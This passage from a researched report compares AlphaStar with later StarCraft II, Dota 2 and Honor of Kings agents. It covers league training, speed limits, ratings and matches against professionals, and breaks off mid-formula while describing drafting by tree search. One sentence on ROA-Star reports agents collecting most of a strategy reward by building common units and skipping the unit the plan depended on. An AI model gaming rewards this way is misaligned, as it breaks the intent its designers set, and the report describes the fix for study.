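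Plain self-play did better in these tests than DeepMind's descriptions might suggest. It reached 1,519 Elo, only 21 points below training that mixed self-play with games against harder past opponents. But it forgot more, and its win rate against the past version that gave it the most trouble averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. This matters for interpreting AlphaStar's ladder rating, because a program can have a high rating and still lose to an old strategy.

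### The first version and its games against professionals

The AlphaStar of December 2018 was trained in an earlier form of the league, which ran for 14 days. It played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. It beat TLO 5–0 in its first match, which *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) dates to 12 December. According to Jones, in *DeepMind's AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder*, TLO was ranked 42nd in the world at the end of 2018, but he specialized in Zerg and had to play Protoss in this match. A week later AlphaStar beat MaNa, whom DeepMind placed among the ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score. The agents had improved considerably in between. Korzekwa calculated from DeepMind's charts that the agents TLO faced lost to the ones MaNa faced 94% of the time in training.

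Each professional played a different agent in every game, because DeepMind drew five agents from the strongest mix of strategies in its league. As a result, neither player could learn an opponent's habits in one game and use them in the next, as they might against a person.

MaNa played once more on 24 January 2019, this time live, and beat a new agent that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as people do. Team Liquid's *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) reports that he scouted carefully and beat a mass of Stalkers, a basic Protoss unit, with an overpowering army of Immortals. Korzekwa adds that MaNa found and exploited a blatant failure in how the program managed its units.

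Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, counted this as one human win in 11 games. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages. A commenter on the Team Liquid report wanted separate scores of 10–0 and 0–1. That is fairer, since the programs were different, but one game isn't enough to show that the camera caused the defeat. The losing agent also had half as much training as those that had beaten MaNa. Korzekwa thought these were the two most likely causes, but he couldn't rule out that all the agents had the same weakness and that MaNa needed six games to find it.

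DeepMind had estimated the camera agent's rating at over 7,000, almost level with agents that had the wider view. That estimate came from an internal leaderboard, so it couldn't reveal a weakness that no other agent could exploit. But MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar and had five weeks to think about them.

### The dispute over speed and precision

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in the December games, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its wider view.

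Many StarCraft players disagreed, and on 29 January DeepMind clarified that TLO's action rate was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. This weakens DeepMind's argument considerably, because a few seconds of fighting can decide a StarCraft game. A program with a modest average can still have a large advantage if it concentrates its actions in those seconds.

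Korzekwa looked at the recordings to see whether this had happened. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's average APM was lower than MaNa's, and its five-second peak was 495 APM to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved very little. AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably won it the game, while moving units individually, picking out weak targets and lifting enemy units off the ground.

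He then measured peak APM in 15 professional tournament games. Outside combat, players often reached 550 to 600 APM, partly because holding down one key can repeat a command many times. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and he found no clear case above 400 to 450. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times, and over 500 six times. It also never misclicked, because it sent commands directly to the game without a mouse.

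Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to establish than many critics believed. He had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a fight, he was not an expert player, and his software mistimed some events by a few seconds. But the gap he found is large and consistent with DeepMind's clarification. The 10–0 record is therefore poor evidence that AlphaStar had better judgement than the professionals.

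DeepMind's more substantial reply was to change the rules for the final version, in consultation with TLO. The new AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That limit is less strict than it sounds because, according to DeepMind, one of these actions can count as up to three on the game's own APM counter. On the ladder, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 effective actions per minute, depending on its race, while people averaged 165 to 205. Its fastest moments were slower than theirs. The rate it exceeded only 0.1% of the time was 487 to 655, compared with 671 to 1,259 for people. Some of those human peaks may come from held keys, so the comparison still has the problem that Korzekwa identified. But when he looked at summer ladder games that people suspected were AlphaStar's, the peaks reached only 380 APM and occurred outside combat.

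Vinyals and colleagues also retrained AlphaStar with different limits on how many actions it could take. It reached 1,540 Elo with the normal limit, 1,536 with half as many actions, and 1,392 with no limit. They suggested that an agent allowed more actions spends its training perfecting its control of individual units instead of learning strategies. The final AlphaStar therefore probably did not rely on its maximum speed, although these ratings come from games against other programs, which may punish slowness less than people do.

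AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It could select any group of units at once, and it received details that people have to infer, such as when an enemy unit could next attack. TLO thought the conditions were fair and said that AlphaStar no longer noticed everything when he attacked in several places, but he was an author of the paper and so not an independent judge. The final rules seem close enough to human limits that speed no longer explains most of AlphaStar's success, but nobody has measured how much its precision helped.

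### The final version on the ladder

DeepMind tested the final agents on the European server against people who had agreed to take part but didn't know which opponent was AlphaStar. Each agent played 30 games.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
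| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

Together they won 61 of 90 games, or 68%. This is a poor measure of strength because the ladder looks for opponents of similar rating, so the win rate mostly shows how much stronger or weaker a player is than the opponents it found. The Terran and Zerg agents both won 18 games, for example, but the Terran agent earned a rating 213 points higher because its opponents were stronger. Korzekwa noted that accounts suspected of being AlphaStar won 90 to 95% of their games early in the summer. This is consistent with DeepMind's midpoint agents having started that round of tests on fresh, unranked accounts.

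The ratings take the opponents' strength into account. Under Blizzard's model, a player's chance of winning is about Φ(d/568), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 144 points gives a 60% chance, and a lead of 550 points gives 83%. Thirty games is a small sample, so by the same formula, luck could easily move each of AlphaStar's ratings by 130 points or more.

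Estimating a rating also means assuming that a player's chance against an opponent of a given strength stays the same from game to game. This is reasonable when opponents don't know whom they are facing. If players had known they were facing AlphaStar, they could have watched its recorded games, found a weakness and told others. Its results would then have worsened during the test, leaving no single rating to estimate. DeepMind therefore used anonymous accounts, and it ended an earlier round of tests, with an agent from the middle of training, after people identified the program. Anonymity made the rating more accurate, but it also meant that the test couldn't show how AlphaStar would do against people who had studied it. In OpenAI's public Arena, by contrast, players knew they were facing OpenAI Five.

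There are signs that AlphaStar would have had trouble. Players could often recognise it from a recording because it didn't use control groups, the shortcuts people use to select units. Korzekwa describes games in which it walled itself into its base, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single enemy unit, and kept repeating a plan that wasn't working. These games came from the summer, so the final agents may have been better, but MaNa said in October that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. AlphaStar's network also stayed fixed after training, so it could not adapt between games when an opponent found a trick.

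### The games against Serral

In early November 2019, DeepMind brought AlphaStar to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention. DeepLearning.AI's *Take That, Humans!* reported that people stood in line to play it. Its opponents apparently included Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion and one of the best Zerg players ever.

The evidence for AlphaStar's result against Serral is second-hand. In a Team Liquid forum thread, *Video should be free* (franzji, 2019), a poster linked to two tweets by TLO and wrote that AlphaStar had beaten Serral 4–1 in Zerg mirror matches. Another poster replied that Serral had been unable to use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys. A third thought the games involved Protoss and said AlphaStar would walk into the same trap repeatedly. DeepMind's announcement and paper had appeared a few days earlier, so neither could cover the games.

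AlphaStar plausibly won most of these games, but the races and conditions remain uncertain. If every game was Zerg against Zerg, AlphaStar's lowest-rated agent beat one of the world's best players at his own race, which its ladder results give little reason to expect. Missing hotkeys would help explain that, since professionals depend on them for much of their speed. Chance could also have contributed, since a player facing an equal opponent would win at least four games out of five almost 19% of the time.

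### How strong AlphaStar was

The final AlphaStar was rated above nearly all ranked players, but it probably wasn't good enough to beat champions reliably. To check their method of estimating ratings, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to the last 200 games of TLO, a strong professional but not a champion, and got 6,334. Under Blizzard's model, the Protoss agent would then win about 46% of its games against him, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%.

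The 5–0 win over MaNa is better evidence of strength in a match, but AlphaStar had the advantages in speed and vision, and the games covered only one matchup on one map. The games against Serral are the only known case of AlphaStar beating a world champion, and they are too few and too poorly documented to settle the question. There is no evidence that AlphaStar could reliably beat people who had studied it, and MaNa's win in January 2019 is some evidence that it could not.

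Another team could therefore match AlphaStar with a beatable program, if it reached a rating of roughly 6,000 with all three races, under similar limits on speed and vision, against people who don't know they are playing a program.

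## Later StarCraft II agents and whether they replicate AlphaStar

After AlphaStar, three Chinese companies built StarCraft II programs that, by their own accounts, could compete with Grandmasters or professionals. Beijing-based Inspir.ai made StarCraft Commander (SCC), Tencent made TStarBot-X and later ROA-Star, and SenseTime made DI-star. All four programs were trained with imitation learning and then reinforcement learning, and borrowed much of their method from DeepMind. Whether any of them replicated AlphaStar depends on how much of AlphaStar's task a replication has to cover.

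### Grades of replication

An independent team can repeat a result like AlphaStar's more or less completely:

- A full replication plays the same game under the same rules at comparable strength. For the final AlphaStar, this means all three races, several maps, a camera, a limit on speed, and a rating of roughly 6,000 against people who don't know they are facing a program.
- A narrow replication reaches comparable strength in the same game under easier rules, such as a single race, a single map or no camera.
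- A transfer uses the same methods to reach comparable strength in another game. This grade matters more for Dota 2, since AlphaStar's main successors play StarCraft II itself.

The first AlphaStar, which beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018, also played under narrow rules. A program can therefore be a narrow replication of the final AlphaStar but an almost full replication of the first.

StarCraft II's three races give six possible pairings, and the final AlphaStar played on four maps, for 24 combinations of pairing and map. A program that plays only one race's mirror match on one map has to master just one of these. The full task is less than 24 times as hard, because much of what a program learns in one combination is useful in the others, but the narrow program never has to deal with most of the game's units and strategies.

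### SCC and the first AlphaStar

Inspir.ai showed SCC at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2019, where visitors could play against agents of different strengths and styles. *SCC* (Wang and Peng, 2019) described its level as "competitive human level", which is very vague. The full paper, *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021), gave much better evidence. At a live event held by the company on 21 June 2020, SCC beat TIME and TooDming, two professionals who had both won professional championships, 2–0 in separate best-of-three matches.

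The conditions were close to those of the first AlphaStar, because inspir.ai had started from DeepMind's January 2019 announcement and worked out many of the details itself. It also adopted z, the summary of a human player's strategy.

| | First AlphaStar | SCC | Final AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | Terran against Terran | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | One | Four |
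| View | No camera | Raw game data | Camera |
| Speed | 277 actions per minute on average | About 400 on average, with peaks below 1,000 | At most 22 actions in five seconds |
| Human opponents | Two professionals | Two professionals | Anonymous opponents on the ladder |
| Games won | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 61 of 90 |

The table leaves out the single game MaNa won against an AlphaStar agent with a camera. Wang and colleagues don't mention a camera, but they write that SCC used the game's raw interface and that its set-up resembled the first AlphaStar's, so SCC almost certainly had no camera to move.

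Four games is a small sample, since a player would win all four against equal opponents about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also don't say which race TIME and TooDming normally play, which matters because TLO didn't play his usual race against the first AlphaStar.

Speed is a bigger problem, because SCC had no explicit limit on its actions, only the delays from computing each one and from choosing when to look at the game again. During reinforcement learning its average rose from 250 actions per minute to about 400, so extra speed was evidently useful. Wang and colleagues consider this comparable to top human players. But, as Korzekwa found, human averages include a lot of clicking that achieves nothing, and professionals are usually slower than this in combat. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent made the same criticism in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft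 II*, their paper on ROA-Star, writing that SCC's action rate exceeded people's by a large margin.

The professionals' impressions make it less likely that SCC won by speed alone, although their comments come from inspir.ai, the company that built it. TIME and TooDming told the company that SCC's control of individual units could still improve, and that its economy, constant expansion and harassment impressed them more. In the first match against TIME, SCC built many Vikings, Terran aircraft that can also land and fight on the ground, and used them landed. People seldom did this, and according to Wang and colleagues, some players then copied it.

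Before the event, inspir.ai had tested SCC against four ranked players from the Korean server, with five games each.

| Opponent's league | Opponent's rating | Days of SCC's training | Games won and lost by SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,800 | 23 | 5–0 |
| Master | 5,000 | 30 | 4–1 |
| Grandmaster | 5,500 | 39 | 3–2 |
| Grandmaster | 5,200 | 47 | 5–0 |

Inspir.ai asked some of these players to try crude early attacks that might exploit the program, and Wang and colleagues report that it handled them well. The 3–2 result is still the most informative. If Korean and European ratings meant the same thing, which they may not, the Terran version of the final AlphaStar would win about 83% of its games against a player rated 5,500, but it would lose at least two games in a five-game match about a fifth of the time. Given SCC's result, it could therefore be as strong as AlphaStar or considerably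 weaker.

SCC kept improving after that match. Its internal Elo rating was about 1,070 on day 39, and the agents that played TIME and TooDming were rated above 1,500. A gap of 430 points means the later agents would win about 92% of games against the earlier one. But Inspir.ai calculated these ratings from games between successive versions of the program, so they may overstate the improvement against people.

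SCC also shows that a team could get a good start without DeepMind's huge collection of human games, which had seemed an obstacle to copying AlphaStar. Inspir.ai had 105,034 recorded games, about a ninth as many as DeepMind. Its engineers trained imitation networks on the full set and on a sample of only 4,638 games, and both peaked at a win rate slightly above 70% against StarCraft's elite bot. The network trained on the small sample soon got worse, though, probably because it was memorising its few games. The quality of the games mattered more than the number. About 17,000 games by players rated above 5,300 gave a win rate of roughly 85%, ten points more than a similar number of games by a wider range of players. The larger collection did help once the engineers processed more games in each training step, and the final imitation network won 97% of its games against the bot.

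### Copying the league on a smaller scale

Copying AlphaStar's league was harder. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes how Tencent first tried to follow DeepMind's design with far fewer computers, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. All of them played Zerg mirror matches on one map. The agents kept getting better at beating their earlier versions, but within five days the league had very little variety of strategies left. Han and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration and to the nature of Zerg mirror matches.

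Restarting the exploiters was also a problem for Tencent. AlphaStar's exploiters became strong again within a day or two of going back to the imitation network. Tencent's league produced games so much more slowly that the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days. With less training, the exploiters stayed too weak to threaten the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. They also started out weaker than AlphaStar's, because Tencent's imitation agent sometimes lost to players in the Platinum league, one below the Diamond league that AlphaStar's had reached.

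Han and colleagues made several changes:

- They trained six further imitation networks on games that featured particular units or plans, such as Mutalisks (a flying Zerg unit) or an early attack with workers. Exploiters that started from these networks already played differently from one another.
- Some exploiters continued from an earlier exploiter instead of starting again. The rule picked one that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, as close to 50% as possible. If the candidates won 10%, 35% and 47%, for example, the new exploiter would continue from the one at 47%. It would be slightly weaker than the main agent but close enough to find something.
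- They wrote a few rules for situations that rarely come up in training but matter a lot. When the main agent saw enemy aircraft, for example, it received a penalty unless it was likely to build something that led to a defence against them.
- Late in training, they added a penalty for moving too far from the version of the main agent that had joined the league about 12 hours earlier. AlphaStar had a similar penalty for moving away from human play, but Tencent's imitation network was too weak to be a good guide for long.

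Tencent tested these changes in week-long training runs. The varied exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, the hand-written rules helped only slightly, and the new penalty helped a lot. Han and colleagues concluded that a faithful copy of AlphaStar can't succeed with limited computation. Their evidence supports this for Zerg mirror matches with a weak imitation network, but it doesn't show that every small copy would fail.

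SCC's engineers had met a milder version of the problem. As the agents in their league got stronger, exploiters that started from the imitation network took longer and longer to train. Their solution was "agent branching", which starts a new agent from the current main agent and pushes it towards one strategy:

1. The engineers measure how well the main agent plays when it has to follow each of several hundred strategy summaries. Against the main agent playing freely, its win rate ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on the summary.
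2. They pick a summary, usually the one with the highest win rate if they want a strong exploiter quickly.
3. They copy the main agent and train the copy with a reward for winning and a further reward for following that summary.

Agent branching trains a copy of an existing agent, which starts out strong and soon becomes a specialist. For example, exploiters rewarded only for winning rarely learned to carry out the reaper rush, an early attack with fast Terran infantry, well. Agent branching produced an exploiter that could, so the main agent had to learn a defence, which also worked against people. Inspir.ai used the same method to create one of its three main agents, which trained for only about 15 days.

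ROA-Star, which Tencent presented at NeurIPS in 2023, combined these ideas. Half of its exploiters started from the imitation network and practised human strategies that the main agent carried out badly. Another 30% started from the current main agent and refined one of the strategies the main agent was best at. The remaining 20% worked as in AlphaStar. The first group needed a stricter reward, because an agent could collect most of AlphaStar's reward for following z by building the common units on the list and skipping the one that the plan depended on. ROA-Star gave these exploiters credit for each item they built in the right order, but only up to their first mistake.

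Huang and colleagues also trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days and compared it with ROA-Star after the same training time. In tests against all agents from both leagues, the copy's lowest win rate against any opponent was 1%, while ROA-Star's was 44%. In the copy's league, exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. This casts some doubt on DeepMind's league, where the main exploiters' ratings also fell, because they may have become worse at finding weaknesses rather than running out of them. Tencent's copy ran on fewer computers and for less time than the original, so it can't show which happened.

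DeepMind's published recordings of its ladder games give some support to the less flattering explanation. Huang and colleagues point out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon plans such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds defensive towers next to the enemy's base. AlphaStar rarely sent scouts, so it detected these plans too late. Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent used the same few kinds of unit in all six of its Zerg mirror matches, though six games may be too few to show how it would have played in others.

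To make ROA-Star scout, Tencent trained a separate network on human games to predict what the opponent had built out of sight. During training, the system compared these predictions with the truth and measured the error as

H = −Σ y log P

where P is the probability the network gave to each possibility, and y is 1 for the true one and 0 for the others. The agent then earned a reward equal to the largest fall in H over the next 30 seconds, or nothing if H didn't fall. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Stargate, which produces aircraft, and the network gives this a probability of 25%. The error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If a scout then sees the building and the probability rises to 90%, the error drops to about 0.11 and the agent earns 1.28. The agent therefore learns to look where it expects to find out most.

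In a test on a five-day version of Tencent's AlphaStar copy, adding the predictions and the scouting reward raised the win rate against one plan based on Stalkers from 22% to 52%. Against three other plans, the win rate rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

The three projects at inspir.ai and Tencent all found that exploiters restarting from human play weren't enough for a smaller league, and all of them let some exploiters start from stronger agents. TStarBot-X and ROA-Star both came from Tencent and share at least one author, and both papers cite earlier work, so the findings aren't entirely independent. Still, they suggest that AlphaStar's scale partly made up for an inefficient league, and that later teams could replace some of that scale with better methods.

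### TStarBot-X and DI-star against people

Tencent trained TStarBot-X for 57 days and invited four strong players to play Zerg mirror matches against it.

| Opponent's league | Usual race | Games won and lost by TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Protoss | 11–0 |
| Master | Protoss and Terran | 13–0 |
| Grandmaster (US) | Zerg | 7–0 |
| Grandmaster (Korea and China) | Zerg and Protoss | 4–1 |

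Wang and colleagues described TStarBot-X's results as comparable to two Master players who didn't specialise in Zerg, and they objected to its use of hand-written rules and specially selected human games. The first criticism was fair to an early version of Tencent's paper, which reported only a 5–0 win over a Diamond player and 5–0 and 4–1 wins over two Master players, neither of them a Zerg specialist. It doesn't apply to the later results against two Grandmasters, because both specialised in Zerg. The 24 wins over the Master players still add little, because those players weren't Zerg specialists.

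The hand-written rules make TStarBot-X a less exact copy of AlphaStar's method, but Tencent's tests suggest that the rules added little to its strength. AlphaStar itself relied on human games throughout its training.

Han and colleagues report that TStarBot-X acted somewhat more slowly on average than AlphaStar's Zerg agent and had much lower peaks, so it didn't win by raw speed. It did have the advantage of not having to move a camera. The Grandmaster who won a game against it said that it was poor at multitasking and at dealing with an opponent who multitasked. This sounds like a weakness that a professional could exploit systematically, and Tencent reported no games against professionals. TStarBot-X is therefore a narrow replication at Grandmaster level at best. Han and colleagues don't give the Grandmasters' ratings, which makes it hard to compare their program with AlphaStar's Zerg agent,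 which was rated 5,835.

SenseTime claimed more for DI-star on much less evidence. In a press release of 13 June 2022, SenseTime (2022) announced that DI-star had "successfully reached parity with top professional players in multiple games" after five weeks of training and 100 million games. The company named no opponents and gave no scores. It quoted Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion, who could judge the program's level but worked for SenseTime as head of technical research in its games division.

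SenseTime's other descriptions differ from the press release. In material from SenseCore, its computing platform, the company said DI-star had shown Grandmaster-level ability and played like the world's best professionals. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, rates the main agent as equal to "master or grandmaster" and the imitation agent as equal to Diamond players. Top professionals are far better than Master players, so these descriptions can't all be accurate unless they refer to different agents. SenseTime may have demonstrated a stronger version than the one it released, since the documentation lists stronger agents as work in progress.

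The documentation also links to a video of games against the professional player Harstem but doesn't give the score. Without a record of opponents and results, parity with top professionals is still only the company's claim.

Anyone can download DI-star's trained models and play against them, which makes it much easier to test independently than SCC, for which inspir.ai mainly offers recorded games. The released agents play only Zerg against Zerg, and SenseTime tests them on an old release of StarCraft II because later changes to the game greatly affect how well they play. Four specialised versions each tend towards one style, such as massing Mutalisks or attacking early with Roaches, a basic armoured unit. If the documentation's rating is right, DI-star is a narrow replication around the lower end of AlphaStar's range, much like TStarBot-X.

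### Sixty games against professionals

ROA-Star's matches are the best evidence that another team reached professional strength. It played Protoss mirror matches on one map, and Tencent made it wait at least three frames, about 130 milliseconds, between actions. It averaged below 240 actions per minute and peaked below 800. Huang and colleagues don't mention a camera. ROA-Star had trained for 50 days before it faced the professionals, and its main agent had learned from about a quarter as many steps as one of AlphaStar's main agents.

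Huang and colleagues recognised that a best-of-three match gives people hardly any time to find a program's weaknesses, so they asked three Protoss professionals to play 20 games each, in two sessions a week apart. They encouraged the players to try different strategies and let them watch recordings of their games during the breaks. Tencent let each player choose between a fixed 100 yuan per game and 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid by result, while Cyan took the fixed fee.

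| Professional | Rank among Protoss professionals | Games won and lost by ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |
| herO | 2 | 3–2 |

In a separate test, ROA-Star played two best-of-three matches against herO, who would receive $100 for each match he won. ROA-Star won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1.

ROA-Star won 32 of its 60 games against the other three professionals, or 53%. With so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 66%. This is roughly professional strength, and 60 games are much more convincing than SCC's four or the first AlphaStar's ten. The opponents were broadly comparable, since Huang and colleagues rank MaNa 13th among Protoss professionals.

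Huang and colleagues report that ROA-Star led all three players at first, but that its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. They conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it continually, since it still won at least half its games against each player. But if ROA-Star was ahead of Jieshi and MacSed and finished level with them, both players must have won more than half of the remaining games. They might well have won most of another 20 games. Or they might already have found most of ROA-Star's weaknesses, in which case the results would have stayed close to even.

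Huang and colleagues nevertheless call ROA-Star "superhuman". It won a match against a champion, then lost the next one to him. It clearly wasn't superhuman in the strongest sense, because professionals who had studied it could win about half the time. DeepMind never ran a comparable test of AlphaStar, so ROA-Star might have held up better than AlphaStar against the same players. Its win over Tencent's own copy of AlphaStar is little evidence for this, because that copy had only ten days of training.

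### How much of AlphaStar other teams have matched

SCC and ROA-Star both achieved something close to what AlphaStar did when it made headlines in January 2019, so it is wrong to say that nobody has replicated that version. SCC beat two professionals under almost the same conditions, though it played a different race and acted faster. ROA-Star played the same race as the January AlphaStar under a stricter speed limit, and held its own over 60 games against professionals who were trying to find its weaknesses.

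The four later programs are only narrow replications of the final AlphaStar. None had reported results against strong human players with all three races, or with a camera, and none had an official ladder rating, because their makers had no access to the ladder. Some programs' strength is also much better documented than others'. ROA-Star probably matched the final AlphaStar in Protoss mirror matches, and may have exceeded it. AlphaStar's Protoss agent lost three of its 14 ladder games in that matchup, to opponents who were mostly not professionals.

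It's less clear how hard the remaining step would be. Wang and colleagues say that their method works for any race and that they chose one to save computation and testing. During reinforcement learning, SCC played only Terran mirror matches on one map, but it won at least 96% of its games against StarCraft's strongest cheating bot when playing against the other races and on other maps. The imitation network it had started from won between 8% and 38%, so SCC had learned skills that carried over.

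But that bot is far weaker than a Grandmaster, even though it sees the whole map and gathers resources faster than the rules allow. A program can beat it with solid general play without having learned anything about the strategies that strong Zerg or Protoss players use against Terran. DeepMind's method also didn't produce equal strength with every race, since the final Zerg agent was rated 440 points below the Protoss agent. Similarly, when OpenAI added eight heroes to OpenAI Five, the program played them far below professional level. A team that had built SCC or ROA-Star would probably need more training and some new fixes to cover the whole game, but nothing in these results suggests that it would need a different method.

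## No second team in Dota 2, and Tencent's agents for a similar game

At least three companies built StarCraft II programs after AlphaStar, but no comparable project is known to have followed OpenAI Five in Dota 2. People have built other Dota 2 agents since April 2019, but none is known to have played the five-against-five game at professional level. No one, including OpenAI, has shown professional-level play with the game's full pool of heroes. The closest equivalent to OpenAI Five is Tencent's program for Honor of Kings, a similar mobile game.

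### Dota 2 agents after OpenAI Five

Most of the other learning agents for Dota 2 play the much simpler one-against-one game. The open-source project *DotaClient* trained agents by self-play, typically with 40 copies playing at once, and its videos from January and March 2019 show one-against-one games. *Evolving dota 2 shadow fiend bots using genetic programming with external memory* (Smith and Heywood, 2019) describes bots made by repeatedly varying a set of programs and keeping the better ones. These bots played a single hero, Shadow Fiend. *Evolving a Dota 2 bot* (Templier, Hervier and Wilson, 2020) uses a related method for a contest in which both sides played Shadow Fiend and the opponents were the game's own bots. *The Dota 2 Bot Competition* (Font and Mahlmann, 2021) describes another one-against-one contest.

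Malmö University in Sweden did organise a five-against-five contest, but the standard of play was very low. The university's *COG 21 Competition Results* lists three entrants in 2021, each of which played 15 games against the bots that come with Dota 2, five at each of three difficulty levels. The organisers withheld the third prize because it required at least one win, so the third entrant apparently lost every game, including five against the easy bots. The 2023 contest, described in *The Dota2 5v5 AI Competition*, offered $500 for the best entry and let entrants pick any five heroes. By default, its software accepted one command per hero every 0.33 seconds, less than half of OpenAI Five's rate.

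Players have also written bots to practise against. SourcePulse's *dota2bot-OpenHyperAI* describes Open Hyper AI, which adds scripts to Valve's default bots to make them more challenging, though that is still far from professional strength. Valve's *Dota Bot Scripting* describes a system in which each bot scores every mode of behaviour it could adopt, and the highest-scoring mode controls it.

These projects are weak evidence of how hard it would be to match OpenAI Five, because none of them seems to have had anything like OpenAI's resources. An unreported private project could also exist, but a professional-level Dota 2 agent would probably have attracted attention. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey from October, still cites OpenAI Five as its example of superhuman performance in the game.

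### Tencent's one-against-one agent

Tencent, the company behind TStarBot-X and ROA-Star, publishes Honor of Kings, which has the same basic form as Dota 2. Tencent's agents for the game are known as JueWu or Wukong.

Tencent first built an agent for the one-against-one mode, in which both players use the same hero. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it separately for each hero by self-play. They used a modified version of PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and rewards inspired by OpenAI's.

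The modification dealt with out-of-date games, which had also been a problem for AlphaStar. PPO compares how likely an action is under the new network with how likely it was under the network that played the game. Suppose this ratio is 20, and the action turned out worse than expected, with an advantage of −1. PPO's usual limit doesn't apply here, so the action contributes 20 × −1 = −20 to the objective and can cause a very large change to the network. Ye and colleagues' version, which they called dual-clip PPO, adds a second limit that stops the contribution at 3 × −1 = −3. Beyond that point, the action has no further effect on the update.

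The agent played best-of-five matches against five leading professionals, each using a hero they specialised in. It won all five matches and 15 of the 16 games. From 2 to 5 August 2019, ranked players at ChinaJoy, an event in Shanghai, could win a smartphone worth $600 by beating the agent. The agent won 2,096 of 2,100 games (99.8%).

This test went better than OpenAI's 2017 public test of its one-against-one program, when people found several simple tricks to beat it. The prize gave players in Shanghai a good reason to look for such a trick. But they had only four days at a public event to study the program, so some might have learned to beat it with more time.

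### Learning from several teachers

Playing with five heroes on each side is harder because a hero's best action depends on its teammates and opponents. There are about 4.9 million ways to pick two teams from 17 heroes, but about 214 billion from 40. OpenAI Five learned with randomly chosen heroes from the start. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents Tencent's alternative, which begins with fixed teams and brings in the full variety later:

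1. The engineers divide 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Each group forms two teams of five that are about equally strong, judging by records of human games. A separate network, the teacher, learns to play each pair of teams through self-play.
2. A larger network, the student, learns to copy all four teachers. This is called distillation.
3. The student continues with reinforcement learning, now with teams drawn at random from all 40 heroes.

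Distillation resembles imitation learning, but the student learns from a teacher's probabilities for every possible action, whereas a recorded human game shows only the action the player chose. Training reduces the error

L = −Σ p log q

where p is the teacher's probability for an action and q is the student's. If a teacher attacks with probability 80% and retreats with probability 20%, a student that gives both 50% has an error of 0.69. The error is lowest, at 0.50, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student also learns to match the teacher's estimates of future reward. It controls the heroes while it learns, so it gets the teacher's guidance in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

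Tencent compared this method with its own version of OpenAI's approach, which used random heroes throughout. Each run had the same amount of hardware.

| Heroes | Method | Hours for teachers | Hours for distillation | Hours with random teams | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random heroes throughout | – | – | 192 | 192 |
| 20 | Teachers first | 72 | 48 | 24 | 144 |
| 40 | Random heroes throughout | – | – | More than 480 | Not finished after 480 |
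| 40 | Teachers first | 144 | 48 | 144 | 336 |

Teachers saved only a quarter of the time with 20 heroes, but they made a much larger difference with 40. After 480 hours, the network trained on random heroes was still 400 Elo points below a reference agent that had specialised in ten heroes. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 9% of games against that agent.

This is good evidence that teachers help, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's approach must fail with a large pool. Tencent stopped the comparison after 20 days, while OpenAI had trained its program for ten months. The paper also calls OpenAI's attempt with 25 heroes an example of "learning collapse", although OpenAI had reported slow but continuing improvement.

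### Drafting by tree search

OpenAI Five could evaluate every possible pair of teams before a game, but Tencent had 214 billion pairs, too many to evaluate in practice. It used Monte Carlo tree search instead, which mostly explores the more promising choices. Each point in the tree is a partly completed draft, and each branch adds one hero. The search repeatedly follows branches to a new point, estimates how good that draft is, and uses the estimate to update the average value of every choice that led there.

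The search also has to try choices that look slightly worse, in case the first estimates were wrong. A standard rule, the one Tencent used, follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

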